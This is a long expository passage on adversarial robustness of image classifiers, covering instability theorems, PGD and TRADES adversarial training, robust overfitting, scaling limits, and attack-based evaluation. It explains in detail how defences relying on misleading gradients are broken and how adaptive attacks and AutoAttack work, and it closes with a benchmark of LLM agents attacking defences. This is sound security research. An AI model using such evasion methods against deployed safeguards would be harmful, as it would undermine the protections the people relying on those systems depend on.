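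The theorem also does not restrict developers who enlarge the network as their dataset grows. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rule out solving the instability problem, but they believe a solution requires a change of method. For their data source, the change could be as simple as counting the stripes in the data before choosing the architecture. Nobody knows whether a comparable count exists for photographs.

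### Two networks that fit the same data

The 2023 theorem rules out this remedy, because stable networks of the same architecture exist for its tasks. In two dimensions, the construction starts with a square whose corners are at (±0.707, ±0.707), on the circle of radius 1. Half of all draws are corners of this square, each equally likely, and have label 1. The other half have label 0 and lie on the circle near (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), where at least one coordinate is larger than 0.849 in absolute value.

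A network with four hidden units can output 1 for every point in the square, including its edges, and for no other point. Each unit becomes active when an input crosses one of the four sides, and the network outputs 1 only if no unit is active. This "tight" network labels all training, test and future inputs correctly. But every corner lies on the network's decision boundary. A tiny nudge to the corner (0.707, 0.707) in a random direction stays inside the square only if both coordinates decrease. This happens with probability 1/4, so the nudge changes the output with probability 3/4.

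Moving each side outwards to 0.778 produces a "wide" network with the same architecture. It also labels everything correctly, and its label for every input stays the same when that input is shifted by any distance less than 0.07.

With d features, the square becomes a cube that extends from −1/√d to 1/√d in every direction. Its 2^d corners again lie at distance 1 from the centre, and the tight network needs 2d hidden units. (Adding more units or layers does not affect the argument.) A random nudge from a corner stays inside the cube only if all d coordinates move inwards, so it changes the answer with probability

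1 − 2⁻ᵈ.

For d = 10, the chance that a random nudge changes the answer at a given corner is 99.9%. For d = 3,072, the chance that it leaves the answer unchanged is about 10⁻⁹²⁵. A single random nudge changes the answer at all m given corners at once with probability at least 1 − m/2^d.

Half of the draws are corners, so the tight network is unstable on nearly half of a typical sample. Bastounis and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that, for any t between 0 and 1/2, the probability that at least a fraction 1/2 − t of n inputs is unstable is at least 1 − exp(−2t²n). With 60,000 inputs and t = 0.01, the probability that at least 49% are unstable is above 99.999%.

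The stable network in this theorem can be much more robust than the one in the 2021 theorem. The construction's adjustable gap ε, which was 0.2 in the example with the square, here measures the separation of the classes instead of the size of the attack. The wide cube extends to (1 + ε/2)/√d, halfway to the nearest inputs with label 0, and its network withstands any perturbation shorter than ε/(2√d). Because ε can be almost √d − 1, this radius can reach nearly half the length of the inputs when d is large, while the tight network has a radius of zero on the same data.

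The theorem's heading describes such instability as undetectable, which is true if one looks only at the loss on the data, since that is zero for both networks. But adding a little noise to the inputs reveals the instability almost immediately, because in high dimensions nearly every small random change to a corner changes the answer. The networks of Szegedy and colleagues withstood random noise but not adversarial perturbations, so the 2023 theorem concerns a different kind of instability from the one that makes image classifiers hard to test.

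Training on noisy data would also disfavor the tight network. Bastounis and colleagues accept that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training inputs, and worst-case training could overcome this instability. They warn that checking every point near every input may require too much computation in high dimensions. Their 2021 objection to worst-case training does not apply here, because a stable network exists with the same architecture.

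### Small weights and Lipschitz constants

Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss, and some also limit the network's Lipschitz constant. Neither measure separates the tight network from the wide one. With ReLU units, the score of both networks before the final threshold has the form

s(x) = −κ · Σᵢ [max(0, xᵢ − b) + max(0, −xᵢ − b)],

where b is 1/√d for the tight network and (1 + ε/2)/√d for the wide one. The network answers 1 if s(x) is at least zero. The positive factor κ scales the incoming weights and constants of the hidden units. Dividing κ by a million makes them a million times smaller and the score change a million times more slowly, but s(x) is still zero inside the cube and negative outside it. The boundary stays where it was, and so does the instability. A penalty on the constants would even slightly favour the tight network, whose constants have size κ/√d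 instead of κ(1 + ε/2)/√d.

The same factor explains why a stable and an unstable network can be arbitrarily close in their weights. The two networks have identical weights, and their constants differ by κε/(2√d), which approaches zero as κ does, but the ratio between the constants is 1 + ε/2 for every κ. With 3,072 features, the wide network's constants must be about 6.5 times as large as the tight network's for it to tolerate perturbations of length 0.1. If they are only 1% larger, it tolerates perturbations of length at most 0.0002. The networks are close in absolute terms because both are shrunk together, so their closeness does not mean that a small relative change in the weights turns a very stable network into an unstable one.

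Bastounis and colleagues argue more generally that forcing the network to choose a label creates instabilities, however smoothly the score changes. A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee stability by itself, because stability depends on the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, and scaling the score changes both by the same factor. At a corner, the score equals the threshold, so the margin is zero. A certificate computed from the margin and the Lipschitz constant would correctly give the tight network a radius of zero there, whatever κ is.

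The theorem also depends on its choice of losses, which compare only the final labels, 0 or 1, so a corner with a score of exactly zero counts as perfectly classified. Most training uses losses that depend on the score itself, such as the logistic loss, which is log 2, or about 0.69, at a corner with score zero. Adding a small positive constant to the score lowers this loss at the corners by more than it raises it at the points with label 0, if the sample contains about equally many of each. It also moves the boundary away from the corners. The tight network therefore does not minimise the logistic loss, although it minimises every loss the theorem covers.

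### Certified data and future inputs

The wide network is stable for the source described above, but not for every source. If all the corners move outwards until they lie on the boundary of the wide cube, the wide network fails the way the tight one did. A network can therefore be perfectly stable for one source and unstable on half of the data from another.

The theorem's last part moves only k of the 2^d corners outwards. The wide network still labels every input correctly and is stable everywhere except at these k corners. Each draw hits one of them with probability k/2^(d+1), so a sample of n inputs misses all of them with probability

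(1 − k/2^(d+1))ⁿ.

With ten features and one moved corner, a randomly drawn input has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being unstable, or about 0.05%. A sample of 1,000 inputs has a 61% chance of containing no unstable inputs. In that case, a verifier could certify the network on the whole sample, but the next input would still have a 0.05% chance of being unstable.

Bastounis and colleagues link the unseen corners to "dark data", data that exist but are inaccessible. To minimise the risk from them, they recommend certifying networks on datasets whose size grows exponentially with the number of features. With d features, a tester would need about 2^(d+1) draws on average to encounter a single moved corner, or around 10⁹²⁵ draws for 3,072 features.

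But the failure is as rare in use as in testing. With one moved corner and 3,072 features, the probability that the next input is unstable is about 10⁻⁹²⁵. The risk is noticeable only if k is a sizeable fraction of 2^d, and then an ordinary test set is likely to contain unstable inputs. If a draw is unstable with probability u, the chance of certifying n inputs and then drawing an unstable one is u(1 − u)ⁿ. For any k and d, this is at most about 1/(2.7n), or about one in 27,000 for 10,000 test inputs.

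Exponentially large datasets are therefore needed only to rule out failures of exponentially small probability. Such failures could still matter if inputs were not drawn at random, because someone who knew the position of a moved corner could submit that corner as an input. Certifying past data would not prevent this, but running a verifier on the new input would detect the instability.

### Whether training selects the unstable network

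For each source in the 2023 theorem, there is a stable network with zero loss and also an unstable one. The theorem does not establish which of them an algorithm produces. Bastounis and colleagues write that algorithms based on minimising the loss "could be structurally incapable of distinguishing between stable and unstable solutions". This is true of an algorithm that stops at an arbitrary minimiser of the losses they consider, but gradient descent has an implicit bias towards some minimisers. Vardi and colleagues proved that this bias can lead to instability, but for a different kind of data.

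In the 2021 theorem, the choice of network affects how often it fails more than whether it fails. Every network of the chosen architecture fails near at least q inputs of a sufficiently large sample. But with 100 hidden units and a radius of 0.00004, a network with a perfect score may be stable on none of the draws or on 89% of them. The theorem does not determine which of these networks training would find.

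Gradient descent might not find the shortcut network in this example. At that radius δ is 0.00002, so the network's incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 50,000. The slope of the loss with respect to an incoming weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies, so gradient descent would change the weights on x₂ extremely slowly. But many developers first rescale every feature to a similar spread, which would make x₂ as easy to use as x₁.

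Bastounis and colleagues leave a related question open. They ask whether the stable networks, whose size grows with the data, approximately minimise a worst-case loss, and whether an efficient algorithm could then compute them. (Their companion theorem, on networks that exist but that no algorithm can reliably compute, concerns ordinary losses.)

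## Training against worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training replaces the loss at each data point with the largest loss within the perturbation radius of that point, which separates the tight network from the wide one in the cube example. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on perturbed images in 2014, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. It looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over images x with labels y, of

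max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ℓ∞ norm at most ε,

where L is the loss. The inner maximum is the loss at the worst permitted perturbation of one image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on those worst cases.

### The inner search

Computing the inner maximum exactly would take far too long for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD):

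1. Start from a random perturbation δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value of x + δ.
3. Change every entry of δ by a fixed step α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut any entry that now exceeds ε or −ε back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss at x + δ.

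For CIFAR-10 they used seven repetitions with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255.

A network with two pixels and two hidden units is enough to show one step. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes in grey levels, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and let the score near a ship image be

s = 6 − 0.25 · max(0, δ₁ − δ₂) − 0.5 · max(0, δ₂ − δ₁).

A positive score means "ship", and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose the random start is (7, −3), where the score is 3.5. Only the first hidden unit is active there, so raising δ₁ and lowering δ₂ both reduce the score. The first step leads to (9, −5), and the fourth instruction cuts this back to (8, −5), where the score is 2.75. Two more steps lead to (8, −8), where the score is 2 and the loss is 0.13, and no further step raises the loss.

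The network is still unstable at this image. At (−8, 8) the score is −2, so the label is wrong and the loss is 2.13. The search misses this perturbation because it starts on the other side of a ridge in the score. The weight adjustment that follows doesn't fix this either. The second hidden unit causes the wrong label, but it outputs zero at (8, −8), so its weights don't affect the loss there and the adjustment doesn't change them.

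### What a low training loss proves

The loss on a misclassified image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the true worst-case loss averaged 0.01 over the training images, at most 1.4% of them could therefore have an adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues make this inference when they write that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no permitted attack succeeds. But PGD returns the loss at only one permitted perturbation, which is a lower bound on the maximum, so a low value may mean either that the network is stable or that PGD failed to find a perturbation with a higher loss.

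Mądry and colleagues' evidence that the search seldom fails is experimental. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, although the perturbations themselves were far apart. In the two-pixel example, half of all starts lead to each peak, so a few restarts would reveal both. But 100,000 restarts would miss a peak reached from one start in a million about 90% of the time. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist, and conjecture that no method using only slopes will find much better ones.

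In their own tests, longer searches found more failures. The CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of unperturbed test images, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, accuracy fell from 93.2% under a 40-step attack to 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts.

For the outer minimisation, Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, provided that the maximum is exact and the loss has no kinks. PGD only approximates the maximum, and ReLU networks introduce kinks. Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial training loss fell steadily.

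Convergence proofs exist, but each assumes away part of the difficulty. For a linear classifier the worst perturbation has an exact formula. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) assumes that some linear classifier separates the training data with a margin γ larger than the radius α. Apart from a term for the starting weights, the worst-case training loss after t steps is then at most

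1/t + (ln t)² / ((γ − α)² · S),

where S is the sum of the step sizes. Convergence is therefore slow when the radius is close to the margin.

For neural networks, *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) and *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) assume that the loss is smooth and has a single peak within the radius, which excludes the two-pixel example. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) instead assumes very wide networks and proves that training reaches a small robust training loss. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) reduces the necessary width and running time from exponential to polynomial for ReLU networks.

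All four results on neural networks are about the training data. Montasser and colleagues proved that success on that data does not necessarily carry over to new inputs.

### Search steps, network size and radius

Training would take much less computation with a single search step. Mądry and colleagues tried this with ε = 8/255, but the networks adapted to the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces and did not become stable under PGD. Later single-step methods do better, but their robust accuracy can still collapse. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one of them nearly matched PGD training on CIFAR-100 at the three smaller of four perturbation sizes, but at the largest its robust accuracy was 0%, compared with 4.1% for PGD training.

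The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training, but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Enlarging the networks lowered the adversarial loss. This result is consistent with Bastounis and colleagues' claim that no fixed architecture suffices, but it is much weaker, because it shows only that some networks were too small, while their claim covers networks of every size.

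A larger radius covers more perturbations but makes the task harder. For PGD training on CIFAR-10 at four increasing perturbation sizes, *Time-Efficient Evaluation* gives robust accuracies of 47.0%, 33.3%, 22.3% and 11.5%. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which makes the task impossible. The usual radius of 8/255 is far smaller, but it isn't entirely harmless, as the comparison with human labelling will show.

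### Weighing accuracy against stability

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

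L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term rewards the right label. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the original and the perturbed image, whether or not the label is right. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of stability. (The search for δ has to begin slightly away from x, because at x itself the second term is at its minimum and has no slope.)

For a network of moderate size on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031, the choice of 1/λ had a large effect:

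| 1/λ | Accuracy | Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy falls by 9.6 points and robust accuracy rises by 24.1 points. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, the same change lowers accuracy by only 0.25 points and raises robust accuracy by 4.6. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the dataset. The experiment doesn't show whether the loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the task or from the training, because it compares networks from only one method.

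Zhang and colleagues prove that a sum of this form is an upper bound on the robust error. But the bound contains the true maximum, so replacing that maximum with the result of PGD loses the guarantee here too.

### Early stopping

With a larger network, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under a similar attack. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) attributed most of this advantage to when training stopped.

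Ordinary training can usually continue until the training loss is close to zero without harming test accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that prolonged adversarial training can increase robust test error, an effect they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate reduction, then rose to 51.4% while the robust training loss kept falling. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. When they reproduced TRADES, its robust test error rose from 44.1% at its best to 50.6% at the end of training.

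Plain PGD training reached a robust accuracy of 56.8% when stopped at the best point, matching the published TRADES result. Penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping, and only additional unlabelled images sometimes did better. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation radius grows, and its bound on the gap between training and test loss also grows with the radius.

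Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop training, which makes the resulting score slightly too high. The statistical guarantee for future inputs also no longer applies, because it requires that the test images play no part in choosing the network. Setting aside part of the training data for this choice avoids both problems.

### Real and generated data

The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues suggested that stability needs more data than accuracy does. Large collections of labelled photographs are expensive, but image generators can now produce millions of CIFAR-like pictures. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured how adding such pictures to the training data affects a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network had an accuracy of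 77.2% and a robust accuracy of 56.9% under 40-step PGD when it was trained adversarially on only the original CIFAR-10 images. These figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8% when 90% of the training images came from a pool of 50 million generated ones. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well.

Part of this gain probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues always used the network from the end of training, and the version without generated images was trained on the same 50,000 images a thousand times. Still, the gain of about 17 points in robust accuracy is twice what Rice and colleagues got from early stopping on CIFAR-10.

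### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more data and larger networks would eventually solve CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. To the results they fitted formulas such as

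loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, with B and E depending on image quality. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and the loss approaches E.

The formulas helped them divide their computing budget between network size and data. Their best network reached 93.68% accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, the latter about three points above the previous record. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Training used 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Even with perfect generated images, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Coming close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times as many as this network used.

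To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network had misclassified. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right. In some of the images the network got wrong, the perturbation had made the object unrecognisable, and in others it had produced a clear picture of something else. The team classed 727 images as invalid for such reasons. Without them, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

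This weakens the earlier argument that human labelling is an accurate and stable classifier at 8/255, because some perturbations of that size change what people see in these tiny pictures. The 90% figure is rough, though. The three labellers also made mistakes on the unperturbed pictures, so the perturbations don't account for the whole shortfall. On the other hand, the attack targeted the network, and perturbations aimed at people might fool them more often. The agreement with the fitted limit may also be partly luck, because the limit is extrapolated a long way from one family of networks.

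### The leading scores in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust entries for three datasets were:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best accuracy of any ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
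| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. AutoAttack only gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, so an untried attack could lower any of these figures. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all networks without adversarial training fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pretraining on unlabeled images doesn't remove the weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), one vision transformer pretrained this way fell from 78.0% accuracy on ImageNet to 8.4% under a PGD attack.

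All three leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), an operator that developers insert into a network after adversarial training. Wherever an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the operator replaces it with that average, which blocks small variations. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and scores 1.6 points higher, though *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer, which is not on the leaderboard, comes close to the leader in robust accuracy (74.97%) and is more accurate on unperturbed images (95.76%).

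The newest entry Bunzel found is from 2024, so the top of the leaderboard had not changed for well over a year. The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks is partly due to differences in design and training data. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

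Training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer processed 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, its 10,000 passes over 50,000 thumbnail-sized images would take about 43 hours.

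### Outside the trained threat model

The training objective covers only perturbations within the chosen norm and radius, so even a perfect solution would guarantee little beyond them. Stability at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 implies stability under ℓ2 perturbations only up to a radius of 0.031. The usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single input value by about 16 times 8/255. Conversely, stability at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 implies stability under ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 2.3/255.

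Some stability may carry over to other norms in practice. Mądry and colleagues report that their MNIST network, trained for the ℓ∞ norm, kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 4.5. They measured this with PGD alone, so a better attack might find more failures. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacks ten RobustBench networks under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms (ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes) and concludes that testing several norms exposes failures that testing only one misses.

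A larger radius in the same norm can be just as damaging. The accuracy of the MNIST network dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded the training radius of 0.3. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a seemingly more favourable result for a vision-language model, which labels images by comparing them with written descriptions. The model was trained with a radius of only 1/255, and its reported robust accuracy on photographs of pets was 68.93% at 4/255. But the test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both of which follow slopes. Such strong resistance at four times the training radius needs to be confirmed with other kinds of attack.

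Ordinary image corruption is usually outside the threat model. Brightening a picture by a tenth of the pixel range changes every value by about 25/255, three times the usual radius of 8/255. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 pushes about a third of the values past that radius. An adversarially trained network may cope well with either, but its AutoAttack score is not evidence that it will, and Bunzel warns that robust accuracy may be quite different under corruption or a change of data source. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined 21 robust ImageNet classifiers and concluded that a high score does not mean a network sorts images as people do.

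## Testing a trained network with attacks

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with attacks, programs that search for adversarial examples. When a search succeeds, it disproves stability at that input, and anyone can check the result by running the network on the perturbed image. A failed search does not prove stability, because a better attack might still find an adversarial example.

Suppose a network labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 3,000 of those 9,000. The robust accuracy on the test set is then at most 60%. If the test images were drawn independently from the same source as future inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the robust accuracy on future inputs is at most 61.5%. The attack gives no lower limit for either figure. Testing more images reduces the sampling error, but a weak attack will miss about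 the same share of failures among a million images as among ten thousand.

### Why random noise is a poor test

Adding random noise to an image many times and checking whether the label changes is the simplest test. For the linear ship-and-frog classifier, this test would practically never have found the instability. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues show that the problem is general in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat near an image with n values and passes at a distance ε from it. A perturbation drawn evenly from all those with ℓ2 norm at most r then crosses the boundary with probability at most

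½ · (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, this is below 10⁻¹⁹² when the noise is twice as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation. It is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the noise is five times as long, and about one in ten million when it is ten times as long.

High accuracy, widespread instability and resistance to noise can also occur together. Suppose images of ships and frogs are spread evenly over two balls, one for each class, of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. The centres are only 0.2 apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. According to Sutton and colleagues' theorems, this boundary correctly labels at least 99.99999% of inputs, although the balls overlap. A perturbation of length 0.2 can also produce a wrong label for at least 99.99999% of inputs. But random perturbations of up to that length produce a wrong label at most about once in 44,000 draws.

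They split three datasets into two-class problems, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a small network on each. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. They changed each correctly labelled image along a single direction, the slope of the loss, to look for an error. When they found one, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the change that caused it. The table gives results for images not used in training, with medians over some of the two-class problems.

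| Dataset | Images with an adversarial example | Of these, noise succeeds at 2× | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

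At ten times the length, noise succeeded far more often than the formula for a flat boundary predicts. For CIFAR-10, the formula predicts that 2,000 draws would expose at most 0.02% of the images, but they exposed 40.6%. This gap may be explained by the curvature of real boundaries and by the search in one direction, which can overestimate the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were half the measured one, about five of the 2,000 draws would cross even a flat boundary. The experiments therefore support the warning about moderate noise better than they support the exact formula.

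Noise easily revealed the instability of the "tight" cube network of Bastounis and colleagues because half of its inputs lay exactly on the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that even a small gap between classes can keep noise from revealing an instability. In their two-class model, the chance that noise changes a label stays above zero in any number of dimensions if the classes touch along a flat face, but shrinks exponentially with the dimension if a fixed gap separates them. Training on noisy CIFAR-10 images barely reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack and considerably lowered their accuracy.

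### Slopes that mislead the search

PGD and similar attacks follow the slope of the loss, so they fail when the slope gives no useful information. For example, the linear ship-and-frog classifier, with weights of +1 and −1, gives one image a score of 20. Its designer might try to protect it by rounding every pixel value to one of 16 evenly spaced levels before computing the score. A tiny change in a pixel would then almost never alter the rounded value, so the slope would be zero, PGD would never move from its random start, and the classifier would appear stable.

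In fact the rounding has achieved nothing. The levels are 17/255 apart, so a change of 8/255 in the harmful direction moves about 8 in 17 pixel values to the next level, and each of these takes 17/255 off the score. Together they take off 3,072 × 8/17 × 17/255, or about 96, as much as without the rounding. An evaluator who leaves the rounding out when computing the slope finds this perturbation easily. (Rounding does give real stability when the values lie far from the points where it switches levels, as in the second task of Schmidt and colleagues.)

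Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this problem was. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed stability against an attacker with full access to the network. They left out papers that offered proofs. Seven of the nine defences relied on misleading slopes, which had three causes:

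- Some defences contained a step such as rounding that has no useful slope.
- Some made random choices each time they processed an image, so a slope computed for one set of choices was wrong for the next.
- Some ran the image through so many successive computations that the slope became vanishingly small or enormous.

Athalye and his co-authors adapted the search to each cause of misleading slopes, for example by averaging the slope over many random choices. Under the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen, the attacks cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% on MNIST. These figures are for each defence alone, although some papers had combined theirs with adversarial training. The two defences that did not rely on misleading slopes were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept an accuracy of 47%,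 in line with its published claims, and the other kept 15% at about half the radius.

### Signs of an unreliable test

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that suggest a search has failed. The examples below are invented, except for the two-pixel network, which PGD failed to fool when the search started on the wrong side of a ridge.

| Sign | Example | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
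| A single step beats a long search | One step lowers accuracy to 40%, but 100 steps lower it only to 55% | The long search has probably got stuck |
| An attack without access to the network beats one with access | Perturbations computed on another network leave 35% accuracy, while following the network's own slopes leaves 60% | Extra information cannot make the best attack weaker |
| Accuracy stays high at a very large radius | A CIFAR-10 network keeps 35% at a radius of 0.5 | Every image can become the same grey, so the true figure is at most 10% |
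| Random sampling finds errors that the search misses | In the two-pixel network, 100 random perturbations find an error with 96% probability | The search has missed a failure that is not even rare |
| A larger radius makes no difference | Accuracy is 52% at both 8/255 and 32/255 | No image's nearest error would lie between the two radii |

With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy must fall to zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label.

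A test can be wrong even when none of these signs appears. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise a trend of treating the list as sufficient proof that slopes are reliable. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and found that the five signs miss some cases. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might be incomplete.

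### Tests adapted to each defence

After 2018, it became normal to test a new defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with that defence in mind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around all of them, although the designers of each had attempted adaptive tests. This shows that neither peer review nor an adaptive test by a defence's own designers was enough to prevent false claims. It does not show that every defence of the period was weak, because the researchers chose the thirteen to illustrate a variety of approaches.

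No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

### AutoAttack

An automatic test is still useful for comparing many networks on equal terms. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, whose settings stay the same for every network, dataset and norm. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no slopes. It tries random changes to square patches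 of the image and keeps those that help.

An image counts as stable only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a network labels 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly, and one attack fools it on 3,000 of those 9,000 while another fools it on 2,900. Used alone, the attacks give robust accuracies of 60% and 61%. If the second attack succeeds on 500 images that the first one missed, the combined robust accuracy is 55%. Croce and Hein also found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed dramatically but at least one always worked well.

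AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable but prevent it from adapting to an unusual defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the RobustBench leaderboard allows for this by listing each network's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy, the figure from the most successful evaluation so far. The MeanSparse operator in all three leading networks has zero slope over the range of values it flattens, much like rounding. Square Attack partly guards against misleading results from this, but gains from MeanSparse should also be tested with an attack adapted to it. Tests of this kind may all miss a deliberately hidden fault.

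### Testing by AI agents

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that stability under small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They argue that testing has become even harder as research has moved to language models. Someone testing an image classifier can fix the radius and easily count wrong labels, but someone testing a language model has to allow almost any input and decide which answers are harmful, often with another language model as the judge. Slopes are also less useful for text, and people still find stronger attacks than programs do. A failed automatic search is therefore even weaker evidence of stability for a language model than for a classifier.

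AI agents might take over some of the adaptive testing of image classifiers that people now do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents built on language models can do this. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed versions of the images within a set radius (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). It succeeds if the defended network's accuracy falls below half its original value.

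The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 that Google had rewritten as exercises for students. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Among single models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. A tester who looked only at the exercises would have seen little difference between the two models. Nobody appears to have published scores for models released in 2026, which may well do better.

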